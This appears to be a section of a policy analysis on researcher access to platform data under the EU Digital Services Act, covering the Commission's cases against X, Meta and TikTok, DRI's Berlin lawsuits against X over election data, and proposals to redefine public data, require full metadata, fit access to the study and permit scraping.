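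On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate accused the Commission of trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The department also warned that the fine could have significant implications for other US companies. The jurisdiction argument is easier to make for xAI Holdings, a Nevada company, than for X, which has its European headquarters in Ireland and 115 million monthly users in the EU.

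Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, replied the next day that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens. AFP's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026) reports that he called the Commission's case "very solid" and said it had a lot of evidence.

### Meta and TikTok

On 24 October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that neither Meta nor TikTok gave researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to Bekavac and Mayer's summary, the Commission objected to burdensome procedures and to tools that leave researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. The second objection could be more useful to auditors than the decision against X, because it concerns the quality of the data researchers receive after approval.

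Meta denied breaking the rules, according to *Meta agrees to two-click reporting of illegal content, avoiding EU fine* (Stanciuc, 2026). TikTok maintains that its research tools comply with the DSA.

On 30 November 2026 Meta settled two other charges from the same set of findings. The European Commission made Meta's promises on reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will need two clicks to reach the reporting tool, instead of 11 to 20. Stanciuc notes that the findings on researchers' access remain unresolved.

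The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) adds that the Commission is still investigating Meta's lack of an effective tool for outsiders to monitor elections in real time, a gap that became serious when Meta closed CrowdTangle. A Commission spokesperson said other investigations had produced no similar agreements because platforms had not offered strong enough commitments. The Commission's newest finding against Meta, from 3 December, concerns scam advertisements, not researchers' access.

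A settlement on access might give researchers better data sooner than a fine followed by years of appeals, but it would bind only Meta. The decision against X is more useful to everyone else because it sets out the Commission's view of what the law requires.

### Two lawsuits in Berlin

Researchers can also go to court themselves. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit in Berlin, has sued X twice over election data, together with the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), which specialises in strategic lawsuits.

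heise online's *Data access for researchers* describes the first case. DRI asked X for public data in April 2024, and X responded with repeated questions. In January 2025 DRI applied again, to study the German federal election, and gave X a week to decide. X still made no decision, so DRI asked the Berlin Regional Court for an injunction. On 6 February the court ordered X to grant unrestricted access, without hearing the company first. According to Democracy Reporting International, the order was to last until shortly after the election.

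X contested the order, and the court granted its request to remove the judge, who had spent three months of legal training at GFF. DRI received no data before the election. After a hearing in May, the court lifted the injunction because DRI had waited too long for its request to count as urgent, and ordered DRI and GFF to pay the costs. But it accepted that a German court could hear such a case.

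German courts typically expect anyone seeking an urgent order to apply within one or two months. A researcher who spends six months answering X's questions can therefore lose the right to one, and an ordinary lawsuit may last until long after the vote.

For Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026, DRI gave X strict deadlines to provide data and sued as soon as X refused. A different judge at the Regional Court decided that DRI had to sue in Ireland. On 17 February 2026 the Berlin Court of Appeal overturned that decision and ordered X to provide public data through its API, without quotas, until 30 June. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains the reasoning from the plaintiffs' side. EU rules normally require people to sue a company where it is based, but they make an exception for torts, which are wrongful acts that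 cause harm. The court treated X's refusal as a tort that harmed research in Germany, so DRI could sue there.

The court also rejected X's other objections:

- X argued that only individuals could be researchers. The court found that organisations also qualify.
- X called DRI "an activist organization with political objectives". The court did not accept that this disqualified it.
- X considered DRI's data protection measures insufficient but didn't specify what was wrong with them.

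Of DRI's income of nearly €6.7 million in 2023, €3.2 million came from the German Foreign Office and €1.8 million from the EU. This public funding doesn't conflict with the independence requirement in Article 40(12), which covers only commercial interests, but it may trouble people who worry about governments influencing research.

The court accepted a request for data from January to June, about three months on either side of the vote. Other election researchers can cite this precedent when a platform asks why they need so much data. It isn't binding, though, and another German court could decide differently, even on jurisdiction.

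Musk responded, "We are open sourcing our algorithm. Not sure what more they want," according to The Standard's *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research*. DRI wanted data on the reach and engagement of posts about the election, which a recommender system's code doesn't contain.

It is unclear whether X complied. Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* reports that the ruling took effect immediately, that X could not appeal and that the plaintiffs could seek penalty payments if X disobeyed. But Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, writing on 6 March, do not mention receiving any data.

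No published finding about the election can be traced to the court-ordered access either. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 55.3% of the vote and Viktor Orbán's Fidesz 36.7%, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a review by the group D-Hub. Most opinion polls had put Tisza ahead, so the result was much less surprising than Georgescu's in Romania. The result doesn't show that the campaign on X was free of manipulation, because a covert network can work for the losing side. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) examines political advertising and coordinated accounts during the campaign, but it is a separate study and can't show what DRI would have found in X's data.

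### What changed in the data

| Case | Legal position in December 2026 | Change in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Commission and X | Fine under appeal; X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out its plan | Free access promised; no improvement in coverage shown |
| Commission and Meta | Preliminary findings | Lower follower minimum 17 days after the findings |
| Commission and TikTok | Preliminary findings | Wider range of videos four months after the findings |
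| DRI and X, 2025 | Injunction lifted | None |
| DRI and X, 2026 | Access ordered until 30 June 2026 | Delivery unconfirmed |

The clearest improvements came from Meta and TikTok, neither of which the Commission has fined over access. In November 2025 Meta lowered its follower minimum for personal Instagram accounts to 100, and in February 2026 TikTok added public videos that it keeps out of the "For You" feed.

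The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that pressure from the Commission helped. Meta had made a larger cut a year earlier, after the Commission had opened proceedings but before it had issued any findings on access. Meta may have planned both changes anyway.

### Redefining public data

Bekavac and Mayer propose four changes to the DSA. The first would define public data by what a platform recommends. If Instagram or TikTok showed a post to people outside the poster's network, researchers could retrieve it regardless of the account's size or the post's format, even after its removal. For example, they could find a recommended post that made a false claim about polling stations, even if the account had only 60 followers.

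The obvious objection is privacy. A recommender system may show a teenager's joke to half a million people, and the teenager may delete it the next morning. Bekavac and Palmieri would protect such people by controlling how researchers use the data rather than by excluding their posts. They also point out that X sold equivalent access for $5,000 a month, so it can hardly argue that the same data is too sensitive for researchers. This is a good argument for access to posts that are still online, but a much weaker one for keeping deleted posts available, unless X's customers could buy those too.

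Under the proposal, a video that TikTok recommended to only a dozen strangers would count as public. A minimum based on reach, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests, would reduce the intrusion. The proposal may also be too narrow. Stories go mainly to an account's followers, so a test based on recommendation could exclude many of them, despite the promise to include every format. The test could also miss accounts that post coordinated comments, because their own posts may never be recommended.

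Of the four proposals, this one would help auditors most, because it would stop platforms from deciding for themselves which accounts count as "publicly accessible". Bekavac and Palmieri noted in July 2026 that the term still had no definition, even after the X case. The Berlin court did not settle what it covers either. The General Court may have to address part of the question when it considers xAI's seventh argument.

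### Full metadata

The second proposal would require platforms to give researchers all the contextual information they send to users' devices, including engagement figures and internal labels. An auditor could then see whether Instagram had marked a video as AI-generated or made it harder to share.

A duty to disclose every field a platform sends to its app could help spammers and expose trade secrets. What the platform had to disclose would also depend on how engineers build the app. Instagram, for example, could keep sensitive fields on its servers and send only the finished screen to the phone. Researchers would then get very little metadata, even if Instagram complied fully.

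The proposal also covers user identifiers, though coded account names would usually be enough and would expose people less.

A list of required fields would be harder to evade than a general rule about what reaches the device. It could include every label users see, every limit on a post's distribution, and when each began and ended. Platforms would also have to document what the fields mean. None of the remedies X has agreed to requires such fields, and Bekavac and Palmieri regard this as one of the main gaps in the plan.

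### Access that suits the study

The third proposal would bar platforms from making an approved project impracticable through quotas or delays. If TikTok approved a study of comments from the last week before a vote, for example, it couldn't impose a quota that made collecting them take a month.

This proposal needs the smallest change in the law. The Commission has already found X's quotas inadequate and asked the company to let researchers request extensions, and the Berlin court removed quotas altogether for DRI. For non-public data, the rules already bar platforms from imposing terms that would hinder the research.

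The main problem is deciding what a study needs. A researcher could ask for every comment on TikTok when a sample would do, and the company could fairly object to the cost. Platforms might also approve fewer large projects if approval brought an open-ended duty to support them. A sensible rule would set a standard quota for everyone and require the platform to raise it when a researcher shows why a sample won't work, as is often true in searches for coordinated accounts. Someone other than the platform would have to settle disputes, and quickly enough that researchers studying an election could get the data before it ended.

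### Permission to scrape

Bekavac and Mayer want the law to let researchers collect public data independently. Researchers could then check a research API's data against the website, and other teams could repeat their work.

Platforms worry that commercial scrapers would pose as academics, and heavy automated traffic costs money. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that platforms could approve researchers' internet addresses or give them specially registered accounts. These safeguards would work well for bulk collection but badly for an audit of the recommender system, because the platform would know which accounts belonged to auditors and could show them less harmful content. For such an audit, researchers would need at least some accounts that the platform couldn't identify in advance.

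In its decision against X, the Commission took a position close to this proposal. According to Marsh and Seiling, it considers that eligible researchers may scrape without asking permission first, since waiting for it could cause undue delay. Researchers must still protect the data and, if X blocks them, show that they qualify.

X's promise is weaker because, as Bekavac and Palmieri point out, X has agreed only to state that its terms do not prohibit eligible researchers from scraping. X could still block their scraping software, and the promise does not bind Meta or TikTok, whose terms continue to forbid scraping.
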